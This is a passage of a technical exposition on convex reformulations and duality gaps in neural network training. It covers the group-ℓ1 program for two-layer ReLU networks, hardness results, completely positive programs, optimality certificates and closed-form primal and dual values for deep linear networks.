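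The dual requires |vᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β for every u of length at most 1, and one can now check this cone by cone. Inside cone i, vᵀ(Xu)₊ equals vᵀSᵢXu. Maximising this linear function over the part of the cone within the unit ball is a convex problem, which has a dual of its own with the same value:

max over u in cone i, ‖u‖ ≤ 1, of vᵀSᵢXu = min over q ≥ 0 of ‖Xᵀ(Sᵢv + (2Sᵢ − I)q)‖

The vector q holds one multiplier for each inequality that defines the cone. To keep the left side at or below β, v must satisfy a condition for every neuron in the cone. On the right side, one suitable q is enough. Infinitely many conditions on v therefore become one condition on v and an auxiliary vector q. Applying the same step to −v handles the absolute value, so the dual has 2K constraints.

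### The group-ℓ1 program

The dual of this finite problem is the bidual, now in a form that fits into a computer:

minimise over aᵢ, bᵢ: ½‖Σᵢ SᵢX(aᵢ − bᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

subject to (2Sᵢ − I)Xaᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Sᵢ − I)Xbᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K

Each aᵢ and bᵢ has one entry per input feature. The vector aᵢ represents the neurons with pattern i and a positive output weight, and bᵢ represents those with a negative one. The penalty sums the vectors' lengths rather than their squared lengths. This is a group lasso, or group-ℓ1 penalty, and it tends to set whole vectors to zero.

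One can verify without duality that this program has the same value as the training problem. A neuron with pattern i and output weight α > 0 contributes α(Xu)₊ = SᵢX(αu) to the outputs, so its contribution depends only on the product αu. When the neuron is balanced, its penalty is the length of αu. If several neurons share a pattern and the sign of their output weights, the sum of their products stays in the cone and yields the same outputs. By the triangle inequality, the length of this sum is at most the sum of their lengths. Every network therefore corresponds to a feasible point of the program whose objective value is no higher than the network's.

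In the other direction, each non-zero vector in a solution gives one neuron:

- aᵢ gives hidden weights aᵢ/√‖aᵢ‖ and output weight √‖aᵢ‖
- bᵢ gives hidden weights bᵢ/√‖bᵢ‖ and output weight −√‖bᵢ‖

The cone constraints make this translation possible. Without them, SᵢXaᵢ could be negative on an active example, but a ReLU neuron with a positive output weight never produces a negative output.

The width of the resulting network is the number of non-zero vectors. It can exceed the critical width because the program may have many solutions. In the earlier example with inputs −√3 and √3, three neurons tie, and any suitable mixture of them is optimal. An interior-point solver, the standard type of algorithm for such programs, tends towards the middle of the set of solutions, so it returns all three neurons for two data points. The pruning argument reduces the three neurons to two, but the smallest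 optimal network has one.

For the two-point data set, the hidden weight u is a single number. A positive u switches on only the input 1, and a negative u only the input −1. (At u = 0 both examples count as switched on, but that cone contains only the origin.) So K = 2, S₁ has diagonal (1, 0) and S₂ has diagonal (0, 1). The cone constraints say that a₁ and b₁ are at least zero and that a₂ and b₂ are at most zero. The program is

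minimise ½(a₁ − b₁ − 1)² + ½(b₂ − a₂ + 1)² + β(|a₁| + |b₁| + |a₂| + |b₂|)

With β = 0.1, the solution is a₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = −0.9, and the other two variables are zero. It translates back into the optimal two-neuron network found earlier, with value 0.19.

The cone constraints are redundant here, and *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) shows that this holds for all one-dimensional inputs without biases. A cone in one dimension is a half-line, so every number or its negative lies in the cone, and aᵢ − bᵢ can take any value c with a penalty of |c|. In higher dimensions, a vector and its negative may both lie outside the cone, and then the penalty for writing the vector as a difference of two cone vectors is more than its length.

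Without the constraints, the program splits into one regression for the positive inputs and one for the negative inputs. Each has a single coefficient, however many one-dimensional inputs there are. Let x₊ be the data vector with its negative entries set to zero. The coefficient for the positive inputs is x₊ᵀy, moved towards zero by β (and set to zero if it would change sign), divided by ‖x₊‖². For the two-point data set, this coefficient is (1 − 0.1)/1 = 0.9.

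### How many patterns

If r is the rank of X, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, then K is at most

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

where C denotes a binomial coefficient. Equality holds for data in general position. The formula is old, and Pilanci and Ergen also quote a shorter upper bound, 2r(e(n−1)/r)^r.

For r = 1 the count is 2 for any n. For r = 2 it is 2n. With one input feature plus a bias, for example, each neuron is active on one side of a threshold, so its pattern depends only on where the threshold falls among the n points and which side is active. With n = 1,000 there are 2,000 patterns and the program has 8,000 variables, which is a routine problem. The shorter bound gives about 7.4 million patterns here, so it can greatly overstate the count.

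For n = 1,000 and r = 10, the shorter bound is about 4 × 10²⁵. The exact count for data in general position is smaller, about 5 × 10²¹, but a program of that size is still too large to write down. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, give the number of variables as about 30¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁴, for only 300 examples with 10 features.

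Pilanci and Ergen show that an interior-point solver needs at most a constant multiple of d³r³(n/r)^(3r) operations, where d is the number of input features. For fixed rank r, this is polynomial in n. The bound does not depend on the network's width, whereas the best earlier exact method, a search by Arora and colleagues (2018), takes time exponential in the width. In convolutional networks, each neuron takes only a small patch of the image as input, so the rank cannot exceed the filter size, which limits the exponent. But the rank can still be 9 for 3 × 3 filters, and the bound then includes the factor (n/9)^27, so it is a weak guarantee even though it is polynomial.

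Some data need far fewer patterns. Sahiner and colleagues discuss "spike-free" matrices X, for which applying the ReLU to Xu, with u in the unit ball, always gives a vector equal to Xv for some v in the unit ball. One pattern, with every example active, is then sufficient. Whitened data (rescaled and rotated so that the features are uncorrelated) are spike-free when there are no more examples than features. The two-point data set is not spike-free, since u = 1 gives Xu = (1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0), and no u gives Xu = (1, 0).

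### Why a zero gap does not make training easy

Pilanci and Ergen cite *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) to argue that no program can avoid the exponential dependence on the rank unless P = NP, but that paper does not settle the question. It proves that training is NP-hard when two hidden ReLUs feed a third ReLU at the output, with no penalty on the weights and an input dimension that grows with the problem. The convex program solves a different problem, with weight decay and at least m* neurons. The 2018 paper also gives a polynomial-time method for fitting the data once the first hidden layer is wide enough.

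Other hardness results for narrow networks have the same limitation. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU is NP-hard, even approximately, and that training two ReLUs is hard even when some weights fit the data perfectly. Neither problem includes weight decay. Both proofs need the input dimension to grow, as did all such proofs until *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) gave one for two-dimensional inputs.

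In their setting, the network has one output, biases and k hidden ReLUs, where k is smaller than n and is part of the problem's input. There is no penalty, and the question is whether the network can reach zero training error. They encode a logic puzzle in the data. Small clusters of points force groups of four ReLUs to form a ridge that can run in only a few directions, and each ridge's direction represents a choice in the puzzle. Because it is hard to decide whether zero error is achievable, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within any constant factor of the minimum.

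As Froese and Hertrich point out, this result is compatible with the convex program. At k = n a network can fit any consistent labels, so the difficulty disappears. Points in the plane plus a bias column have rank 3, so 1,000 of them produce just under a million activation patterns, and the wide problem with weight decay can be solved in polynomial time. In two dimensions, then, training is hard because the width is limited.

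The difficulty of training also depends on the precision of the weights. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, recall that with arbitrary real weights and no penalty, training even one hidden layer is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most theorists believe this is harder than any problem in NP. They prove that training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete when the weights are fractions of reasonable length, so it is still hard, but anyone can check a proposed network quickly.

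Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, address the case that the results for narrow networks leave out, networks with weight decay that are wide enough to have no gap. In their hard instances, every label is 1, and the network must output at least 1 on every example with the smallest possible weights. The dual vector v then has non-negative entries, and vᵀ(Xu)₊ is the sum of the positive terms among vᵢxᵢᵀu. Its maximum over unit vectors u is the length of the longest vector that one can make by summing a subset of the vectors vᵢxᵢ. Choosing the best subset is a form of Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight.

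Checking a single dual vector is therefore a Max-Cut problem, and Wang and Pilanci show that maximising the dual is also NP-hard, even approximately. Because P = D, the hardness carries over to training. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a network within √(84/83) − 1, or about 0.6%, of the optimal value. The theorem covers the hinge loss and similar losses that do not increase when a correct output grows larger, but not the squared loss. It also needs the dimension to grow. In low dimension, only the K subsets cut off by a hyperplane through the origin can produce the longest sum, and one can try them all.

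Wang and Pilanci also show that training is easy in any dimension when the data set is orthogonal separable, meaning that inputs with the same label have non-negative inner products and inputs with different labels have non-positive ones. The problem then splits into two small convex problems, one per class, and two neurons are enough. The two-point data set qualifies, since 1 × (−1) is negative. Its two problems are to find the smallest |u| with u ≥ 1 and the smallest |u| with −u ≥ 1, and their values add up to 2, the minimum norm found earlier. If only the second condition holds, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm comes within about 25% of the optimum.

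### Copositive and completely positive programs

With several outputs, even a single cone can be hard. Squaring both sides of the dual constraint ‖Zᵀ(Xu)₊‖ ≤ β, where Z is the matrix of dual variables, gives for cone i

uᵀ(β²I − Mᵢ)u ≥ 0 for every u in cone i, where Mᵢ = XᵀSᵢZZᵀSᵢX

A symmetric matrix that satisfies such an inequality for all vectors with non-negative entries is copositive. Positive semidefinite matrices satisfy it for all vectors, a stricter condition that is much easier to check. With one output, uᵀMᵢu is the square of a linear function, so maximising it over a cone is a convex problem. With several outputs, it is a general quadratic function, and the maximisation is NP-hard in general. Sahiner and colleagues obtain their copositive program this way, with a separate cone for each pattern.

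They give an exact algorithm that builds the solution one neuron at a time. Each step takes on the order of n^r operations, so the algorithm is practical only when the rank r is low. The difficult part of the bidual is the convex hull of all matrices uuᵀ with u in the cone. They also propose a relaxation that replaces this hull with the set of positive semidefinite matrices that satisfy the pairwise products of the cone's inequalities. This set contains the hull, so the relaxed value is a lower bound.

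Sahiner and colleagues state that the relaxation is exact for up to four input dimensions. This is true for the cone of non-negative vectors, but with a five-faced cone the relaxation can be inexact even in three dimensions. Five unit vectors arranged like the ribs of a half-open umbrella, each perpendicular to the two that are not its neighbours, define such a cone.

Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid listing patterns. They write Xu as its positive part minus its negative part, two non-negative vectors whose inner product is zero. For each neuron they stack these two vectors and the neuron's weights into one vector λ, and they optimise over the sum of the matrices λλᵀ. The outputs and the penalty are linear in this sum. The only difficult condition is that the block for the positive and negative parts must be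 completely positive, meaning it is a sum of matrices zzᵀ with non-negative z.

The matrix has c + d + 2n rows for c outputs, whatever the width or the number of patterns, and the program has the same optimal value as the training problem for a wide enough network. It is still NP-hard to solve, because testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The difficulty now comes from the cone constraint instead of the long list of patterns in the group-ℓ1 program.

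*Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (Prakhya and Yurtsever, 2026) gives an exact program for deep linear networks of any width, under squared loss without a penalty. A linear network can represent any matrix whose rank does not exceed the width of its narrowest layer, so the program needs to account only for this rank limit, not for depth. The paper expresses the limit as a condition on the product of two positive semidefinite matrices, then adds all products of variables as new variables, which makes the objective linear. All the non-convexity is then in one constraint, membership in a generalised completely positive cone. The size of the program depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

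The completely positive program is convex but differs from the bidual. Suppose a linear network with a one-neuron bottleneck has to reproduce the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The best rank-one matrix leaves a squared error of 1, so the minimum objective is 1/4 in Prakhya and Yurtsever's scaling. The bidual allows sums of rank-one matrices, which can produce any matrix, so the bottleneck does not constrain it and its value is 0. The completely positive program has the value 1/4, and it closes the gap by using many more variables.

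The program is posed over a cone on which optimisation is hard in general. This problem can be solved without it, because reduced-rank regression, a classical method based on the singular value decomposition, finds the best network. Prakhya and Yurtsever describe the value of their program as mainly structural. A solution of the program also does not always give a network. In the identity example, infinitely many rank-one matrices are equally good, and the program may return their average, half the identity, which has rank two rather than one.

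### Certifying a trained network

As in the two-weight example, we can use the dual to bound how far a trained network is from optimal without solving a convex program. For two-layer ReLU networks of any width, a vector v that satisfies the dual constraints gives the lower bound vᵀy − ½‖v‖² on the optimal training objective.

The vector of residuals r is the obvious candidate for v because it solves the dual when the network is optimal. For other networks, r usually violates a constraint. Let τ be the largest value of |rᵀ(Xu)₊| over all unit vectors u. If τ exceeds β, multiplying r by β/τ makes it satisfy the constraints.

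On the plateau where no neuron is active at the input −1, the objective is 0.595 and the residuals are (0.1, −1), so τ = 1. Shrinking the residuals gives v = (0.01, −0.1) and a lower bound of about 0.105. The objective is therefore within 0.49 of the optimum, and the true distance is 0.405. Computing τ also identifies a useful neuron to add, the one with a negative hidden weight that attains τ.

Residuals can be a poor choice. The network with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fits both labels exactly with an objective of 0.2, so its residuals are zero and give a bound of zero. If we use the labels instead, with r = y, the maximum τ is again 1, and v = 0.1y gives a bound of 0.19, so the network's objective is within 0.01 of the optimum.

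Finding τ takes the most computation, because the search runs over all patterns and, in high dimension, includes Max-Cut as a special case. Overestimating τ weakens the bound but keeps it valid. The ReLU never lengthens a vector, so τ is at most ‖r‖ times the largest singular value of X, which is quick to compute. For the two-point data set with r = y, this estimate is 2, and the bound drops from 0.19 to 0.0975. Eshima and Yamada use the same inequality to show that a strong enough penalty makes the zero network the only optimum. For classification with the hinge loss, when inner products between points in different classes are non-positive, Wang and Pilanci's polynomial-time algorithm finds a dual vector whose objective value is at least √(2/π), about 80%, of D.

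Semidefinite programs also provide lower bounds without listing patterns. Prakhya and colleagues relax their completely positive condition to one that solvers can handle, requiring only that the matrix be positive semidefinite with non-negative entries. On 60 points arranged in spirals, with three classes, the relaxed value is 16.24 and the best network they trained reaches 16.59, so the optimum lies in between. With a penalty ten times weaker, the values are 11.66 and 15.16, and it is unclear whether the relaxation or the training accounts for the difference. The points have two features and hence at most 120 patterns, so the exact algorithm of Sahiner and colleagues could determine which. For 1,000 images of digits, each compressed to 20 features, the semidefinite program took 18 to 43 hours to solve.

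An underestimate of τ, by contrast, invalidates the certificate. If the group-ℓ1 program includes only some of the patterns, its solution is still a real network, so its value is an upper bound on the optimum, not a lower bound. For the two-point data set, the program with only the pattern S₁ has the value 0.595. The dual of this restricted program has the same value, because convex programs of this kind have no gap. This agreement does not prove that the network is optimal, since 0.595 is 0.405 above the optimum.

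### The program in use

Recent applications do not list all the patterns. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, call this impractical and start from an already trained network. They want small changes to the input to have little effect on the network's output, so they penalise an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it.

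Fixing the given network's output weights and activation patterns leaves a convex problem in the hidden weights. The given network is a candidate solution, so neither solving this problem nor repeating the step can raise the objective. This convex restriction searches only a subset of all networks, so it gives no lower bound and cannot show how much improvement remains. The method also has to allow several neurons with the same pattern, because merging them can raise the Lipschitz penalty, although it does not increase the weight-decay penalty.

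Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, apply the program to preference learning, which trains a language model to favour the answers people prefer. They freeze the language model and train only a two-layer ReLU network on its internal features. The convex program for this network uses a random sample of patterns, and they solve it with an algorithm that alternates between simple subproblems. They then freeze the network's hidden weights and adjust its output weights by logistic regression, which is also convex.

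At best, the method needs about 17.6% of the computation of direct preference optimisation, a standard method that updates the language model. Much of the saving comes from not updating the language model. The guarantee of global optimality covers the sampled program, not the full one. Kim and Pilanci bound the difference between the two for random Gaussian data, but a language model's features may not resemble such data.

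## Exact optimal values for deep linear networks, where a gap appears at three layers

A two-layer ReLU network trained with weight decay has no duality gap if it has enough neurons. With three or more layers, a standard network can have a gap no matter how wide it is. Linear networks, which have no activation functions, are the simplest example because both the optimal training objective and its dual bound have closed forms. Wang and colleagues derived correct formulas for both in the minimum-norm problem, but their condition for a zero gap is wrong, and it includes the cases where the relative gap is largest.

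An L-layer linear network multiplies the data matrix X by L weight matrices, so its outputs are XW, where W is the product W₁W₂⋯W_L. If the network has several outputs, the labels form a matrix Y with one column per output. The formulas hold when some W fits the labels exactly and every hidden layer has at least as many neurons as the rank of W.

### What a linear map costs

One can factor a matrix W into L matrices in many ways. The cost of the cheapest way depends only on the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of W, which are the factors by which W stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. For any p > 0, the Schatten-p quasi-norm of W is

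‖W‖ₚ = (σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p)

At p = 2 this is the Frobenius norm and at p = 1 the nuclear norm. For p below 1 it is not a norm, because its value for a sum of two matrices can exceed the sum of their values.

Set p = 2/L. The representation cost of W, the smallest value of ½(‖W₁‖₂² + … + ‖W_L‖₂²) over all factorisations, is then

R(W) = (L/2)‖W‖ₚ^p = (L/2)(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

The proof that no factorisation is cheaper takes two inequalities. The mean of the L squared norms is at least their geometric mean, and Hölder's inequality for Schatten quasi-norms bounds the product of the norms from below:

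(‖W₁‖₂² + … + ‖W_L‖₂²)/L ≥ (‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_L‖₂)^(2/L) ≥ ‖W‖ₚ^(2/L)

Multiplying by L/2 gives the formula. The layers attain this value when, for the singular value decomposition W = GΣHᵀ, the first layer is GΣ^(1/L), the last is Σ^(1/L)Hᵀ, and the others are Σ^(1/L). Each layer then has squared norm σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …, and half the sum over the L layers is R(W). When W is a single number z and L = 3, R(W) is (3/2)|z|^(2/3), as in the problem with three scalar weights.

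Wang and colleagues proved this formula by induction, removing one layer at a time. (The last line of their induction has a misprinted exponent, which does not affect the result.) They believed the formula was new, but it was already in the literature on matrix recovery. *A Unified Convex Surrogate for the Schatten-p Norm* (2016) gives a more general version in which each factor has its own exponent pᵢ and 1/p is the sum of the 1/pᵢ. Setting every pᵢ to 2 gives p = 2/L and the formula above. *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms* (2016) has the corresponding result for two factors, which one can apply repeatedly to handle more.

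The training problem also has to choose W, since many matrices may fit the labels. Let X† be the pseudo-inverse of X. The matrix X†Y fits the labels whenever any matrix does. Every other solution differs from it by a matrix that X sends to zero, and adding such a matrix cannot lower any singular value. So X†Y is the cheapest solution at every depth, and

P = (L/2)‖X†Y‖ₚ^p

Wang and colleagues emphasise that weight decay pushes deep linear networks towards low rank, and more strongly as depth increases. In the minimum-norm problem this bias doesn't change the optimal map, which is X†Y at any depth L. It matters only when the objective allows a worse fit in exchange for a smaller penalty.

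### The norm budget

As in the problem with three scalar weights, Wang and colleagues place the norm budget t on the first L − 2 weight matrices before taking the dual. Let E be the product of these matrices. Neuron j of the last hidden layer has a vector uⱼ of incoming weights and a row aⱼ of output weights, so the network's outputs are Σⱼ XEuⱼaⱼ.

The last two layers allow the same rescaling as a two-layer network. Each uⱼ can have length at most 1 if the neuron pays ‖aⱼ‖. In the early layers, moving a positive factor from one matrix to another leaves E unchanged, and for a fixed product of norms the sum of squared norms is smallest when all the norms are equal. One number t can therefore serve as the cap on every early matrix. This device comes from Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Revealing the Structure of Deep Neural Networks via Convex Duality*. As before, P is the minimum over t > 0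 of (L − 2)t²/2 + P(t), where now

P(t) = minimum of Σⱼ‖aⱼ‖ subject to Σⱼ XEuⱼaⱼ = Y, ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1, and a Frobenius norm of at most t for each early matrix

If a network satisfies the cap t, dividing each early matrix by t and multiplying the output weights by t^(L−2) gives a network that satisfies the cap 1 and computes the same outputs. Hence P(t) = t^(−(L−2)) P(1).

To find P(1), substitute this into the minimisation over t. The best t satisfies t^L = P(1), which gives P = (L/2)P(1)^(2/L). But P is also (L/2)‖X†Y‖ₚ^(2/L), so P(1) = ‖X†Y‖ₚ and

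P(t) = t^(−(L−2)) ‖X†Y‖ₚ with p = 2/L

### The dual value

For a fixed t, put a matrix Z of multipliers on the constraint that the network fits Y. Exchanging the minimum and the maximum gives the dual problem:

D(t) = maximum over Z of tr(ZᵀY), subject to ‖ZᵀXEu‖ ≤ 1 for every allowed E and u

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The constraint means that the largest singular value of ZᵀX is at most t^(−(L−2)). This is because a matrix of Frobenius norm t can stretch a vector by a factor of at most t, and it reaches this factor when it has rank one and is aligned with the vector. The early layers together can therefore stretch u by t^(L−2) and turn it to whichever direction ZᵀX amplifies most.

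Since Y = XX†Y, the objective equals tr(ZᵀX · X†Y). Von Neumann's trace inequality bounds this by the largest singular value of ZᵀX times the nuclear norm of X†Y. With X†Y = GΣHᵀ, the choice Z = t^(−(L−2))(X†)ᵀGHᵀ reaches the bound, so

D(t) = t^(−(L−2)) ‖X†Y‖₁

The primal and dual values differ only in the exponent, which is 2/L in the primal and 1 in the dual. With two layers, both exponents are 1 and the gap is zero. With more layers, D(t) comes from the convex envelope of the quasi-norm in P(t). The unit ball of a Schatten quasi-norm with p < 1 contains every rank-one matrix of norm 1, and the convex hull of these matrices is the unit ball of the nuclear norm.

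### Copying two numbers

The two-point data set has one output, and X†Y is the single number 1. P(t) and D(t) both equal t^(−(L−2)), so there is no gap. The smallest example with a gap has two outputs. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), each labelled with itself, so the network has to copy two numbers. Then X†Y is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1.

| Layers | P(1) | D(1) | Minimum-norm objective P | Lower bound on P from D(t) |
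|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 | 3 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 5.66 | 2 | 5 | 3.30 |

At t = 1 and three layers, the norm cap forces the first matrix to divide its norm between two directions, and the best choice is the identity divided by √2. The second layer's neurons have length 1 and cannot offset this factor, so the output weights must be √2 each, for a sum of 2.83. Each further layer multiplies the sum by another √2.

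The bidual avoids this loss because its network is a sum of branches, each with its own early matrices and the full budget t. One branch copies the first number and another copies the second, each with an output weight of 1, for a total of 2 at any depth.

The last two columns give the corresponding values of the original objective, half the sum of all squared weights. Because D(t) never exceeds P(t), minimising (L − 2)t²/2 + D(t) over t gives the lower bound (L/2)‖X†Y‖₁^(2/L) on P. For three layers this bound is 1.5 × 2^(2/3), or about 2.38, while the best network, whose layers are three identity matrices, has an objective value of 3.

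The bound of 2.38 comes from t = 1.26, where the early-layer term is t²/2 = 0.79 and the output weights of the two branches add 2/t = 1.59. This counts the early-layer term once, although each branch has its own first matrix of norm 1.26. In a real network made of those two branches, the 0.79 would appear twice and the total would be 3.17, higher than with the three identity matrices.

Once every hidden layer is at least as wide as the rank, adding neurons does not change the gap, because none of these formulas contains the width. A two-layer ReLU network with too few neurons has a gap that disappears at the critical width, whereas the three-layer linear network that copies two numbers has the same gap at any width of two or more neurons per layer.

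Unequal singular values also give a gap. If the labels are (4, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the singular values are 4 and 1. For three layers, P(1) = (4^(2/3) + 1)^(3/2), about 6.60, while D(1) = 5. In the original objective, the primal and dual values are 5.28 and 4.39.

### When the gap is zero

Wang and colleagues state that P(t) = D(t) if and only if the singular values of X†Y are equal. The copying example contradicts this, because its singular values are both 1 but at three layers P(1) is 2.83 and D(1) is 2.

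The correct condition for L ≥ 3 is that X†Y has rank at most one. If only one singular value is non-zero, every Schatten quasi-norm equals that value, so P(t) = D(t). If at least two are non-zero, we can rescale them to add up to 1. Each is then strictly between 0 and 1, so raising it to the power 2/L makes it larger. The powers add up to more than 1, so the quasi-norm exceeds the nuclear norm.

The error is in the last step of the proof. Wang and colleagues use the fact that (a + x^p)^(1/p) strictly decreases as p rises towards 1, for a ≥ 1 and x between 0 and 1, where x is the ratio of a smaller singular value to the largest. They conclude that equality requires x = 1. But the expression also strictly decreases at x = 1. It is constant only at x = 0, where the second singular value is zero.

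For a given rank r and a given nuclear norm, the quasi-norm is largest when all singular values are equal, and the ratio of P(t) to D(t) is then r^(L/2−1). The published condition therefore implies a zero gap in the case where the relative gap is in fact greatest. At three layers the ratio is 1.41 for singular values (1, 1) and 1.32 for (4, 1). For (4, 0.01), which is nearly rank one, P(1) is 4.11 and D(1) is 4.01. In the original objective the ratio is smaller, at most r^(1−2/L), which is below r at any depth.

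Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. Their main theorem still holds, because it needs only one standard network with a gap, and the case of singular values 4 and 1 is an example. But they overstate the result in some summaries. In the abstract on the ICLR 2023 website, they state without qualification that the gap is non-zero for deeper linear networks with vector outputs. A network with two outputs and a single training example is a counterexample, because X†Y then has rank at most one.

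### One output

When a network has one output, its labels form a vector y. X†y is then also a vector, so its rank is at most one and there is no gap at any depth. Ergen and Pilanci proved this before the closed forms were available, without calculating either optimal value.

For a given t, the dual constraint is tightest when the early matrices all have rank one and each layer's input direction matches the previous layer's output direction. With one output, the first layer's incoming weights must then point along X†y, up to sign. The proof next fixes hidden weights of this form and optimises only the output weights. This smaller problem is convex and has no duality gap. Its dual has the same value as the full dual, and its primal value cannot be below that of the full problem, so all four values are equal.

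In the optimal network, the first layer produces the labels up to a positive factor, and every later layer passes them on. The optimal objective is (L/2)‖X†y‖^(2/L), where ‖X†y‖ is the length of the vector X†y.

Ergen and Pilanci state their theorem for a sum of m branches, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that this architecture is not standard for more than two layers. This makes no difference when the network has one output. The weight decay penalty on a branch with an output of size a is (L/2)|a|^(2/L), so when L ≥ 3, dividing an output among several branches increases the total penalty. The optimum is therefore a single branch, which is a standard network.

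Ergen and Pilanci also claim a zero gap for networks with several outputs, but their proof fixes the budget of every branch at its optimal value and treats the penalty on those budgets as a constant. Their theorem therefore applies to the branched network but not to the standard one, which has a gap in the copying example. *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex* (2018) had earlier proved a zero gap for deep linear networks with a different penalty, which matches weight decay only at two layers.

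### A positive penalty

Wang and colleagues calculate the gap only for networks that fit the labels exactly, and they expect their results to extend to training with a penalty. The representation cost turns weight decay on a deep linear network into

minimise over W: ℓ(XW, Y) + (βL/2)‖W‖ₚ^p with p = 2/L

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, describe this equivalence as well known and use it to study which maps are optimal when the network approximates a given matrix under squared loss. They prove that the optimal W shares the singular vectors of that matrix and is unique, except for a set of target matrices of measure zero.

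For the lower bound, apply the cap, take the dual for each t, and then minimise over t. The result is the same problem with the nuclear norm in place of the quasi-norm:

minimise over W: ℓ(XW, Y) + (βL/2)‖W‖₁^(2/L)

At L ≥ 3 this is not convex in W, but it is convex for each fixed t. One can compute the bound by searching over the scalar t and solving a convex problem at each value.

On the two-point data set, a three-layer network with output m at the input 1 has the objective (1 − m)² + (3β/2)|m|^(2/3). At β = 0.1, the optimum is m ≈ 0.95, with a value of about 0.147. As β rises, the optimal m falls until it reaches ½ at β ≈ 0.794, where m = ½ and m = 0 have equal objective values. Beyond that point, only m = 0 is optimal. This jump fits Kamber and Parhi's theorem that, for a chain of scalar weights, the optimal output does not shrink smoothly to zero as the penalty grows. In a two-layer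 linear network, the optimal m is 1 − β/2, which falls gradually to zero at β = 2. The gap at three layers is still zero for every β, because the nuclear norm and the quasi-norm agree for a single number.

With two singular values, a strong enough penalty can close the gap. Take the labels (4, 0) and (0, 1) again, with half the squared error as the loss and three layers. Each singular value σ of the labels contributes separately to the optimal objective, and the network drops it once β exceeds (σ/2)^(4/3). This threshold is 0.40 for σ = 1 and 2.52 for σ = 4. At β = 0.5, the optimal three-layer map has the singular values 3.68 and 0, while the optimal two-layer map has 3.5 and 0.5. The three-layer network's preference for low rank does not appear in the minimum-norm problem.

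| β | Optimal objective | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.34 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 7.15 | 7.15 |

At β = 0.5 the best network already has rank one, but the gap is positive because the optimum of the nuclear-norm problem still has rank two. That optimum has rank one from β = 3^(1/3), about 1.44, onward, and the two optimal values are then equal. So with a penalty, a rank-one optimal network does not guarantee a zero gap, because the optimum of the relaxed problem must also have rank one.

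### Dualising only some of the layers

Exchanging the minimum and the maximum for all the early layers at once produces the full gap. Wang and colleagues also consider exchanging only some of them. Keep the first l early matrices in an outer minimisation, and move the remaining L − 2 − l inside the maximum over Z. For fixed outer matrices, the inner ones contribute only their largest stretching factor, t^(L−2−l), to the constraint on Z. What is left is the capped problem of an (l + 2)-layer network, whose value the primal formula gives. Hence the partial dual has the value

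t^(−(L−2)) ‖X†Y‖ₚ with p = 2/(l + 2)

The exponent is 1 at l = 0, which gives the value D(t), and 2/L at l = L − 2, which gives P(t). Wang and colleagues reverse this assignment in one sentence, where they describe l = 0 as the primal problem, but their definition, formula and subsequent chain of inequalities all agree with the order given here.

With five layers and t = 1, the values are:

| Early layers kept outside | Singular values (1, 1) | Singular values (4, 1) |
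|---|---|---|
| 0 (the dual) | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 (the primal) | 5.66 | 12.44 |

Each layer kept outside raises the bound when X†Y has rank two or more. Wang and colleagues also require unequal singular values, but the bound rises just as steadily in the (1, 1) column, where they are equal.

The bidual of a partial dual is again a network. Its first l layers are shared, and it then splits into branches. It needs at most nc + 1 branches for n examples and c outputs. As in a standard network, all outputs use the shared layers under a single norm limit, but each branch has the full limit for its own layers. Tightening the bound this way makes the problem harder, because the minimisation over the outer matrices is not convex. For linear networks, the closed form makes that minimisation unnecessary.

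### The same non-convexity with ReLUs

The rank condition has a counterpart for deep ReLU networks. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, study the cost of representing a function on a whole region of inputs, with weight decay on everything except the biases. They define a function's cost R as the smallest average squared Frobenius norm of the L weight matrices needed to represent it, and extend this definition to limits of networks. They prove that R^(L/2) is a quasi-norm up to constant functions, just as the Schatten quasi-norm is for linear maps. For L > 2, with at least two inputs and two outputs, the set of functions with cost at most 1 is not convex.

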